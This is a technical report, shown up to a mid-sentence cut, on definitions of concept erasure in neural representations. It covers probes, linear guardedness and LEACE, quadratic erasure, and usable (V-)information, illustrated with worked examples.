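# Linear and nonlinear recoverability as definitions of removing information from neural representations

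## What does it mean to remove a concept from a representation?

Concept erasure alters a neural network's internal vectors so that a chosen property, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, can no longer be predicted from them. Researchers have tried it since about 2015, first on word vectors and later on the hidden states of language models, but they do not agree on when it has succeeded. A more flexible classifier can sometimes still easily predict a property that no classifier of a simple kind can, so whether the property has been removed depends on the definition of removal.

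A neural network turns a word, a sentence or a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each of its layers turns one vector into another. Any such vector is a representation of the input, written X from here on. Word embeddings, the older kind, give each word one fixed vector. The word2vec embedding trained on Google News text, for example, holds three million words and phrases with 300 numbers each. A language model computes a new vector for every word in its context at every layer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers. The concept to be removed, such as gender, is written Z. It is usually encoded in patterns across many of these unlabeled numbers rather than in a single one.

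### How a concept gets in unasked

Training usually does not penalize a network for keeping more information about the input than its task needs. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Each sentiment had as many tweets by Black authors as by white ones, with dialect used as a proxy for race, so knowing the author's race could not help with the task. They then froze the network and trained a second classifier to predict race from its vectors. The classifier was 64.5% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the original task was instead to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, accuracy was 71.5% for race, 60.1% for gender and 59.4% for age group.

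For comparison, a network trained to predict race directly from the same text reached 83.9% accuracy, so the vectors contained much of this information even though they were built for another task. A classifier could also predict race with 84.7% accuracy from the vectors of DeepMoji, a public encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji.

This also happens with properties other than demographics. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks incidentally encode linguistic properties, even when the main task has no use for them. One reason to expect this is that a language model's vectors carry all the information in a sentence, as long as the model never gives two different sentences the same vectors (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*). That information includes the author's dialect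 if the wording reveals it.

### Probes and chance level

The second classifier in these experiments is a probe. To build one, researchers run labelled inputs through the frozen network, store the representations, and train a classifier to predict the label from them. They then score it on examples it has not seen. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the gender of the name that signs off a prompt. The probe scored about 0.50 at the input layer, peaked at 0.717 at layer 5, and scored between 0.61 and 0.68 at most later layers.

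A score like 0.717 is hard to interpret without knowing chance level, which is the score of the best predictor that ignores the representation. With two equally common classes, chance level is 50% accuracy. If 70% of the people in the data are men, it is 70%, because the probe can always answer "man". *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure discussed in the next section, applies the same idea to any measure of error, taking chance level to be the lowest expected loss that a constant prediction can reach.

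Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues for a stricter baseline, which is what simple features of the input already predict. Some well-known claims about what language models represent hold up against a baseline that uses only the text, and others mostly don't. This is a serious objection if the question is whether a network computed something itself. It matters less for erasure, where the question is only whether the information can be read from the representation.

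### Straight lines and curved ones

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If the vector has two numbers, each input is a point on a plane, and the classifier predicts one class on each side of a straight line. In 300 dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line. Logistic regression, the most common probe, is a linear classifier.

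Four equally common points on the sheet form a square around the origin. The corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are women, and the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are men. No straight line separates the women from the men. The best line cuts off one corner and classifies three of the four points correctly. Logistic regression does not find even that line. It minimizes a smooth penalty on wrong and overconfident predictions, and because the average woman and the average man are both at the origin, the penalty is lowest when every weight is zero and the predicted probability is 50% for every point.

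Nonlinear classifiers can separate the two groups because they can draw bent or closed boundaries. A kernel machine labels a new point by a weighted vote of stored training examples, based on how similar the point is to each. If similarity falls off with distance, a point near (1, 1) gets the label of the examples around it. A multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each (for instance, replacing negative values with zero) and combines the results. Two such units are enough for the square. One computes a + b and the other −a − b, where a and b are the two coordinates. After negative values are set to zero, the two outputs add up to 2 for both women and 0 for both men.

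### Independence, entropy and mutual information

Defining removal as statistical independence requires no reference to a classifier. X and Z are independent if the representations of women and men follow exactly the same distribution. Seeing the vector then doesn't change the probability of either gender, so no method, however complex, can predict gender better than chance.

To measure how far a representation is from that state, one needs a unit of uncertainty. The entropy of Z is

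H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

summed over the possible values z. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Write H(Z|X) for the entropy of Z that remains, on average, once X is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Suppose a dataset is half women and half men, and the representation is a single binary digit that is 1 for 75% of the women and 25% of the men. Without the digit, the entropy of gender is 1 bit. Given the digit, one gender has probability 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the entropy falls to −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits. The difference, about 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between the digit and gender. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

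In the square of four points, each coordinate alone carries 0 bits of information about gender, but the two together carry the full bit.

The mutual information in a real network can't be computed exactly, because the true distribution of its vectors is unknown. A probe can still give a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues show that the entropy of Z minus the probe's average log loss (its penalty in bits for the probabilities it gave) is never more than the true mutual information. A good probe can therefore prove that information is present, but a bad score doesn't prove that it is absent. For example, logistic regression on the square yields an estimate of 0 bits when the true value is 1.

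### Why anyone would want to erase a concept

Fairness is the oldest motive for removing a concept. Elazar and Goldberg consider systems that help decide credit ratings, insurance rates or hiring. Leaving gender or race out of the input is not enough, because other features correlate with them, and free text correlates with nearly everything about its author. But if the vectors given to the decision rule contain no information about gender, the rule cannot condition on it.

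Privacy concerns are less about a classifier's decision than about the stored vectors, because anyone who obtains them can train a probe for any attribute they choose. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 method by Xu and others that removes from a classifier's input the directions the classifier does not use. This removes private information that is irrelevant to the task, but leaves any private attribute that the classifier uses.

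The third use is scientific. A successful probe shows that a concept is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, a language model from Google, passing the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words, and measuring how much the predictions suffer. High probing scores did not reliably indicate what the model used. However, the test depends on how completely the concept is erased. If the predictions do not change, either the model never used part of speech, or it still used information about it that the erasure missed.

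### The first well-known attempt

Erasure became popular through work on word embeddings. In these embeddings, the difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* roughly equals the difference between the vectors for *king* and *queen*. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that in the Google News embedding, the difference between *man* and *woman* also roughly equals the difference between *computer programmer* and *homemaker*.

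Their remedy starts from a gender direction. They took ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, *Mary* and *John*, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and extracted the direction along which these differences vary most. One direction, g, accounted for the majority of the variance. They then removed it from every word that ought to be neutral:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

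The term (w·g)g is the projection of the word vector w onto the gender direction g. The formula subtracts this projection and rescales the result to length one. For example, if g = (1, 0), subtraction moves a word from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and rescaling then moves it to (0, 1). Words that are gendered by definition, such as *grandmother*, keep their gender component, and a further step places the two members of each chosen pair at equal distance from every neutral word. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Benjamin Schmidt with a simpler 2015 proposal, which removed several gender dimensions from the whole embedding.

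The treatment worked by their own tests. They used the embedding to generate analogies to *she* and *he*, and asked ten crowd workers whether each one was stereotyped. A majority said yes for 19% of the top 150 analogies before the treatment and 6% after it. For example, *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to *nurse* became *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to *physician*. Scores on two standard tests of word similarity changed by less than half a point, and the score on a standard analogy test did not change.

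The formula guarantees less than these results suggest. It makes w′·g = 0 for every neutral word, so a classifier that predicts gender using only the direction g gives the same answer for all of them. It does not guarantee that other classifiers will fail, and *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) later used a different one to recover gender from the treated vectors.

### Three definitions of removal

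If defeating one classifier is too little, how many must fail? The literature contains three answers.

1. Linear guardedness: no linear classifier predicts Z from X better than chance level.
2. Guardedness against a class V: no classifier in a stated set V, the adversary class, predicts Z from X better than chance level.
3. Independence: X and Z are statistically independent, so that I(X;Z) = 0.

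Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the terms "guarded with respect to a hypothesis class" and "linearly guarded". They scored predictors by accuracy, with the majority class as chance level. *LEACE* instead uses expected loss, for every loss function that is convex in the prediction (roughly, bowl-shaped, like the penalty in logistic regression). The square of four points is linearly guarded only under the second definition, because one line reaches 75% accuracy but no linear predictor beats a constant answer under any convex loss. In this report, linear guardedness means the version with convex losses.

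The general definition of removal is guardedness against a class V of classifiers, and the linear definition is the case where V contains only linear classifiers. The general definition can also be stated in bits by counting only the information that classifiers in V can extract, called V-information or usable information.

Independence is the limiting case in which V contains every possible classifier. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, base their notion of "perfect nonlinear guardedness" on it. They also require the erased vectors to keep as much information about the originals as independence permits. This requirement is needed because, as *MUtE* (2026) notes, a function that maps every input to the same vector achieves independence but destroys all other information.

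Independence implies guardedness against any V, and guardedness against any V that includes the linear classifiers implies linear guardedness. The reverse implications do not hold. In the square example, the attribute is linearly guarded, but a network with two hidden units recovers the full bit. The guarantees proven so far also fall short of what the field aims for. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, name protection against all adversaries as the field's goal. Simai and colleagues describe the methods before theirs as a choice between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear erasure, which does better in tests but leaves open whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

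The three definitions differ in who they assume will try to recover the concept from the vectors, and this has to be settled before anyone can call the concept removed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes linear erasure as the restricted case in which adversaries use only linear predictors. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) imagines an auditor who has to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes, and who follows standard practice by training a logistic regression on its hidden states. If the vectors are linearly guarded, she will find nothing, even though someone with a small neural network may find a great deal in the same vectors.

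## What does linear erasure guarantee?

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) defines linear guardedness exactly. A linear predictor computes f(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b holds one constant per class. A loss function L(f(x), z) gives the penalty for predicting f(x) when the true class is z. The loss is convex in the prediction if the penalty halfway between any two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. The log loss of logistic regression, the squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if, for every convex loss, no choice of A and b has a lower expected penalty than the best constant prediction.

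Nobody could check this by trying predictors one at a time. *LEACE* proves that a comparison of averages is enough, because these four statements are equivalent:

1. No linear predictor beats chance level under any convex loss.
2. Every class has the same mean representation, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class label.
4. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

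If the women's vectors and the men's vectors have the same mean, gender is linearly guarded, however else the two sets differ. An auditor can therefore test for linear guardedness by subtracting one mean from the other, without training a probe.

### Why equal means are enough

The proof that the second statement implies the first takes a few lines. It rests on Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Suppose every class has the mean μ, and take any linear predictor f. Within class j,

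E[L(f(X), j) | Z = j] ≥ L(E[f(X) | Z = j], j) = L(Aμ + b, j).

The inequality is Jensen's. The equality holds because f is linear, so its average output over a class is its output at the class mean, and every class has mean μ. The right-hand side is the penalty of a predictor that outputs the fixed vector Aμ + b for every input. Averaged over the classes, f's penalty is therefore at least that of a constant prediction, and no constant prediction beats chance level.

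Convexity and linearity each enter at one step, and the result fails without either of them.

For the converse, take two classes with labels 0 and 1, and let p be the share of ones. The best constant answer for logistic regression is the probability p. At that point, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the expected log loss with respect to the weights is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z).

If the covariance isn't zero, a small step of the weights along it lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant. So if logistic regression can't beat chance level, the covariance must be zero. *LEACE* extends the argument to any number of classes. Zero covariance in turn means equal class means, since

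Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]),

where Z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. A curious consequence is that log loss can stand in for all the others. If the best possible logistic regression is no better than a constant, the same is true of every linear predictor under every convex loss.

### The formula

An affine eraser maps x to Px + b. The covariance of the result with the label is PΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and the class labels. The erased vectors are therefore linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices meet this condition, including P = 0, which deletes everything. *LEACE* picks the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

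r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by WΣ_XZ.

1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by W, so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate.
2. Project: remove the directions in which the whitened vectors correlate with the label.
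3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁺ and add the mean back.

Whitening makes the edit minimal. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, and because these are uncorrelated, the squared error from dropping some of them is the sum of their squared weights. The smallest edit therefore drops only the whitened coordinates that correlate with the label.

An example from the paper's appendix shows how LEACE differs from an orthogonal projection. Let x₁ and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Z. The possible vectors (x₁, x₂) are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for Z = 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for Z = −1. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. An orthogonal projection would set that coordinate to zero, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces (x₁, x₂) with (x₁, x₁), with a mean squared change of 1. It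 can keep the part of x₂ that x₁ predicts because x₁ has no information about Z.

For a binary concept the formula simplifies. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI relates the covariance with the label to the difference between the two class means, δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. If the covariance matrix Σ of X is invertible, LEACE then becomes

r(x) = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

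The fraction is a linear estimate of how far x lies toward one class, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. In the example, the estimate is proportional to x₂ − x₁, which equals Z. The erased vectors are then independent of Z, so linear erasure can remove a concept completely, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also subtracted a single direction, but took it from ten word pairs, which doesn't make the class means equal. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) project orthogonally along δ instead. Their method, Mean Projection, makes the means equal, so it gives the same guarantee as LEACE but changes the representations more.

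Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that LEACE's smaller edit sometimes makes no difference. LEACE and the most similar methods delete the same directions and differ only in where they put the remaining points. A new linear classifier makes identical predictions after any of these edits if it is trained without a penalty on large weights and its loss has a unique minimum. The choice of method matters when there is such a penalty, or when an existing layer takes the edited vectors as input without being retrained.

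### One dimension out of 768

Linearly erasing a concept with k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions from the representation. Every input belongs to exactly one class, so its k label entries add up to 1, and a constant has zero covariance with anything. The k columns of Σ_XZ therefore add up to zero, so at most k − 1 of them can be linearly independent.

*LEACE* had to remove 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, whose base version uses 768-dimensional vectors. Iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it relies on, removed 360 dimensions and still left the tags predictable above chance. Erasing gender, treated as a binary label, took one dimension. After its removal from BERT's representations of short biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

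The method is attractive mainly because the edit is so small that nearly everything else in the vector survives. But the small edit also shows how weak the condition is, since it constrains only the average vector of each class. Two classes of points in 768 dimensions can have the same average and still differ in spread, orientation, number of clusters, or which coordinates are correlated.

### Two guarded concepts that remain readable

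In the square from the previous section, both class means are (0, 0), so the covariance with the label is zero and the LEACE formula returns the data unchanged. The product x₁x₂ still gives the gender of every point, since it is 1 for women and −1 for men.

The same thing happens with smooth distributions as with the four isolated points. For example, two equally common classes could follow normal distributions with mean 0, a narrow one with variance 1 and a wide one with variance 4. Because the means are equal, LEACE again does nothing. But a point far from zero is more likely to belong to the wide class. The two densities cross where x² = (8/3) ln 2, or about 1.85. A classifier that predicts "wide" when x² is above that value gets 83% of the narrow class and 50% of the wide class right, for an accuracy of about 66%.

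This modest leak grows with the number of dimensions. If each vector has ten independent coordinates of this kind, comparing the sum of their squares with 18.5, which is ten times the previous threshold before rounding, raises accuracy to about 93%. With 768 coordinates, the sum is typically near 768 for one class and near 3,072 for the other, and the two ranges practically never overlap.

Extra coordinates do not help a linear classifier. For any weight vector of length one, the weighted sum of the coordinates has mean 0 in both classes and variance 1 or 4, depending on the class, just as in one dimension. The classifier's best accuracy is therefore 58%, however many coordinates there are. A probe that can square its inputs would detect the concept in the same vectors with near certainty.

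### Convex loss and accuracy

The linear classifier can reach 58% accuracy rather than 50%, even though the representation is linearly guarded, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. It counts every error equally, however confident the prediction was, and Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it.

The square shows how a linear classifier can beat chance on accuracy but not on convex loss. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points and classifies three of the four correctly. Let the score be f = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with positive values for "woman". The score is 1 for the woman at (1, 1), −1 for both men and −3 for the woman at (−1, −1). The classifier is therefore right three times by a margin of 1 and wrong once by a margin of 3, so the margins sum to zero. Accuracy ignores the size of the margins, but under a convex loss the one large error adds at least as much loss as the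 three correct answers remove, compared with a constant score of 0. The average log loss is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for answering 50% every time. The average hinge loss equals that of a constant score of 0, which the theorem allows.

The gap can be much larger than 75% versus 50%. Suppose 100 men are at 0 on a single axis, 99 women are at −1 and one woman is at 99. Both groups have mean 0, so gender is linearly guarded. Yet a threshold at −0.5 misclassifies only the woman at 99, for an accuracy of 99.5%. Logistic regression won't find that threshold, because the penalty for this one outlier outweighs any gain on the others. A direct search for the most accurate threshold will find it easily.

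Ranking measures have the same problem, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out for AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, and it is 0.5 for a useless score. A linear score can have a different AUROC even when the class means are equal. In the example with the outlier, a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman 99% of the time. However, a probe that minimizes a strictly convex loss, such as log loss, gives the same score to every point in the data used for erasure, so its AUROC on that data is exactly 0.5.

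Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead define linear guarding in terms of accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier can do significantly better than always predicting the majority class. They acknowledge that Mean Projection can fail this standard, because outliers can pull a class mean away from most of the class's points. Their alternative uses the Tukey median, a point that maximizes the minimum number of class members on either side of any plane through it. Projecting along the line between the two classes' medians forces every linear classifier to make at least n/(d + 1) errors, where n is the number of points in the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions.

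With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, as in their experiments, the bound guarantees only 25 errors among 15,000 words, so accuracy could still be 99.8%. A better proof is unlikely to help much, because they also construct point sets for which no single projection forces more than about n/d errors. A one-dimensional edit can give a strong guarantee for convex losses but not, in general, for accuracy.

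Real word vectors are less pathological than these constructions. In the same experiments, a linear classifier separated male, female and neutral words perfectly before erasure. After two mean projections, its accuracy was 34.2%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that erasure works against ordinary linear probes, but weaker evidence that it works against the best possible linear classifier, because researchers usually train linear probes on a convex loss, and equal class means make probes trained this way fail.

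### What "statistical parity" refers to

The fourth equivalence has a fairness reading, and it is easy to misread. *LEACE* states it as "statistical parity" for every linear classifier. In discussions of fairness, that phrase usually refers to decisions: a lender satisfies it by approving the same share of women and men. The paper's appendix defines it through the expected output of a function f,

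E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every class z,

and proves it for f(x) = Ax + b. It thus covers average scores before anyone applies a threshold.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on the square by x₁ + x₂ and approves those who score above 1. Women score 2 or −2 and men score 0, so both groups average 0, but the lender approves half of the women and none of the men. Linear guardedness rules out a gap in average scores but not this gap in approvals. This matters because credit, hiring and admissions decisions nearly always use a threshold.

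### New data and subgroups

So far we have treated the class means as known exactly, but in practice whoever fits the eraser estimates them from a sample. He and colleagues stress that guardedness then holds on that sample but not necessarily on unseen data. For a rough calculation, suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate, and the sample has 5,000 points per class. The estimated difference between the means is then off by about 0.02 in each coordinate, and these errors combine to a distance of about 0.55 over all 768. After erasure, the true means still lie roughly that far apart, so a linear attacker with enough new labelled data could reach about 61% accuracy.

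A linear probe's chance-level score on the data used to fit LEACE is not evidence that the erasure succeeded, because LEACE guarantees that score by construction. Only held-out data can test whether the erasure generalizes.

Even with the exact means, the guarantee applies only to the population as a whole. He and colleagues study chest X-rays that a hospital shares as vectors so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for pneumothorax. Because having a tube is correlated with the diagnosis, patients with and without a tube can have equal means overall but different means among patients with the same diagnosis.

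For example, let 80% of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and 20% of those without. Suppose one coordinate of the erased vector has these averages:

| | Without tube | With tube |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | 0 | −0.6 |
| Collapsed lung | 1 | 0.4 |

The average is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.2 for patients without a tube and 0.2 · (−0.6) + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.2 for patients with one. The averages are equal, so the tube is linearly guarded, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with and without a tube still differ by 0.6.

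When diagnosis and tube are related, no linear eraser can hide the tube from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis without also removing the linear signal about the diagnosis. If the means for the two tube groups agreed within each diagnosis, at m₁ for collapsed lungs and m₀ for healthy ones, their overall means would differ by (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀), where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of collapsed lungs with and without a tube. This difference is zero only if diagnosis and tube are unrelated or if m₁ = m₀, which means the vectors carry no linear signal about the diagnosis. He et al. prove that this conflict holds for any binary task and attribute. On real X-ray vectors after LEACE, an attacker without the diagnosis predicted the tube less well than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but the tube remained detectable within diagnosis groups. A definition of removal therefore has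 to specify what the attacker already knows as well as which classifiers the attacker may use.

### Matching second moments

The square and the two Gaussians both fail because their classes have equal means but different covariances. Among the women on the square, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so their covariance is 1, while among the men it is −1. A natural remedy is to match the covariances too.

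Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that if all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats chance level under any convex loss. Moments are averages of products of coordinates. First moments are the means, and second moments are averages of products of two coordinates. A quadratic function of x₁ and x₂ is a linear function of the longer list x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂², so the same argument from Jensen's inequality applies to the longer list. Quadratic guardedness is therefore linear guardedness of the vector extended with all squares and pairwise products of its coordinates.

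The QLEACE method applies a separate affine map to each class so that all classes have the same mean and covariance, and it chooses the maps to keep the total change small. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, it multiplies the narrow class by 1.5 and the wide class by 0.75, which gives both a standard deviation of 1.5. The mean and covariance fully determine a normal distribution, so the two classes then have the same distribution and the concept is gone.

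Unlike linear erasure, this method requires knowing each point's class to decide whether to multiply it by 1.5 or 0.75. LEACE uses labels only to estimate the means, then applies the same map to every point. A map that depends on the label can also add information about the label to the data. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and an eraser multiplies the images of one class by 1.1 and those of another by 0.9. White pixels then have the value 280.5 in one class and 229.5 in the other. The variances may match, but a flexible network can infer the class from the range of pixel values.

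Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers on images from which they had erased information about the class labels. LEACE consistently slowed learning. With QLEACE, two modern architectures learned even more slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of the same networks trained on unedited images. They call this backfiring and conclude that existing quadratic erasure methods are unreliable.

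Their label-free variant avoids the problem by applying one projection to all points, which removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most. It leaves some of the quadratic information in place. *MANCE* (2026) uses a similar projection as a low-compute first step. Together with LEACE, this projection removes at most three dimensions out of 768 or more before a nonlinear eraser is applied. That is enough if the covariances differ in only a few directions. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian example, they differ equally in all directions, so a projection can remove the difference only by deleting the whole vector. Dividing each vector by its length would erase the concept completely in that example, but only because nothing except the length depends on the class.

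Matching covariances across classes would still leave any higher-order dependence. For example, the square can be extended to a cube with eight equally likely corners (±1, ±1, ±1), where Z is the sign of x₁x₂x₃. In both classes, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates correlate. No quadratic predictor beats chance level under a convex loss, but the product x₁x₂x₃ gives Z exactly. Even a linear classifier can still beat chance in accuracy, since a threshold on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ classifies six of the eight corners correctly.

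The same construction works at every order. With N + 1 coordinates and Z as the sign of their product, the classes have the same moments up to order N, but a polynomial of degree N + 1 recovers the concept perfectly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* therefore tries to match the entire distributions of the classes. It describes this as a much stronger constraint than equal means and variances.

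## How does usable information define removal relative to a classifier family?

Whether information can be recovered from erased vectors can depend on whether the classifier is linear, quadratic or a neural network, so a general definition of removal needs a measure that works for any class of classifiers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Like Shannon, they defined information as a reduction in uncertainty, but they measured the uncertainty of an observer who can use only certain predictors.

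### From a family of predictors to bits

A predictor f takes a representation x and returns a probability for each value z of the concept, written f[x](z). It also returns probabilities when it gets no representation, written f[∅](z). A predictive family V is the set of predictors that the observer may use. If the observer is an attacker, V is the adversary class.

Xu and colleagues require V to meet one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V can output a distribution, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution whatever its input, and also when it is given no input. Logistic regression meets this condition because its output is constant when all its weights are zero. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Checklist* that most neural networks also meet it, provided that training can change all their parameters.

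The conditional V-entropy is the uncertainty about Z that remains when the observer sees X:

H_V(Z|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Z)].

The term −log₂ f[x](z) is the penalty in bits for the probability that f gave to the true value. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 0.5 and 2 bits for 0.25. E averages the penalty over the population, and the infimum is the lowest average that predictors in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. The V-entropy is the same quantity without the representation:

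H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Z)].

V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

Usable information is the number of bits by which the representation lowers the best log loss available in the classifier family V. It is never negative, because the observer can always disregard the representation (a property called optional ignorance). If X and Z are independent, it is zero for every V.

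For a numerical concept such as age, a suitable choice of V makes V-information proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. Let V contain the predictors that output a normal distribution with fixed variance ½ and a mean that is a linear function of x. V-information, computed with natural logarithms instead of base 2, is then R² times the variance of age.

The square of four points shows how much the choice of V matters. For logistic regressions on the two coordinates, the best log loss is 1 bit whether or not the coordinates are given, so V-information is 0 bits. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input raises V-information to the full 1 bit. A logistic regression with weight w on the product and zero on the rest gives the true gender a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) at every corner. Its log loss is 0.45 bits for w = 1, about 0.01 bits for w = 5, and approaches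 0 as w grows. If V allowed no weight above 1, V-information would be only 0.55 bits, so limits on the weights are part of the definition of V.

### When a larger family extracts more

Xu and colleagues prove that the best log losses, H_V(Z) and H_V(Z|X), each fall or stay the same when V gains predictors. V-information is H_V(Z) minus H_V(Z|X), so it doesn't always rise as V grows.

A counterexample uses the binary digit that is 1 for 75% of the women and 25% of the men, and a family whose predictors can give a gender only a probability of 1% or 99%. The average penalty is 3.33 bits without the digit and 1.67 bits with it, so V-information is 1.66 bits, although gender has an entropy of only 1 bit. If V grows to include all predictors, V-information falls to the true mutual information of 0.19 bits. The restricted family gives a higher figure because its predictors are overconfident, and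 the digit reduces how often they incur the large penalty for a wrong prediction.

The problem disappears if V contains every constant answer, as logistic regression and ordinary neural networks do. H_V(Z) is then simply the entropy H(Z), and a larger family extracts at least as much as a smaller one. A short calculation, which Xu and colleagues use for the unrestricted case, also gives the exact distance from mutual information:

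I_V(X→Z) = I(X;Z) − inf over f in V of E[KL(p(·|X) ‖ f[X])].

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed because f's probabilities differ from the true ones, p(·|X). If V contains every predictor, it contains p itself, so the smallest divergence is zero and V-information equals mutual information. For any smaller V, V-information equals mutual information minus the KL divergence of the family's best approximation to p. The families in the rest of this section contain every constant predictor.

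### Guardedness with a tolerance

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turn V-information into a definition of removal. An eraser h guards X against Z with respect to V if

I_V(h(X)→Z) < ε

for a small ε. A second version replaces the population with the dataset at hand. For logistic regression, V-information of exactly zero is the linear guardedness of the previous section.

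The definition does not set a value for ε. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of inequality to look for shortcuts in datasets, with a tolerance of 0.01 bits. In one test, they examined SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words shared by both sentences should not reveal the answer, but T5-base, a language model from Google, extracted 0.289 bits from those words alone, compared with 0.969 bits from the full text, so SNLI failed the test.

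V-information is an average, so a tolerance of 0.01 bits can still allow some people's gender to be predicted with certainty. If 0.9% of the erased vectors reveal gender with certainty and the rest reveal nothing, the average is 0.009 bits, which is within the tolerance.

Pointwise V-information makes such cases visible. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, restate its definition for a single input:

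PVI(x→z) = log₂ g′[x](z) − log₂ g[∅](z),

where g′ is the best predictor in V with the representation and g the best one without it. For each exposed person in the example, the value is 1 bit. It can also be negative, when the representation misleads the predictor. The mean over the population is V-information, but the mean over a subgroup is not the V-information of that subgroup, because g and g′ were the best predictors for everyone. An auditor who wants the figure for one subgroup has to fit new predictors to it.

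What the attacker already knows matters as well. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure the information in a representation beyond a baseline C:

I_V(X→Z|C) = H_V(Z|C) − H_V(Z|C,X).

They wanted to know what information a network's layers add beyond the identity of a word. After conditioning on fixed word embeddings, they found that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than previous work had suggested. In erasure, C can be information the attacker has from another source. In the chest X-ray example, the vectors alone have zero linear V-information about the tube, but they have more than zero when C is the diagnosis.

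### Processing can create usable information

Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality: for any function t,

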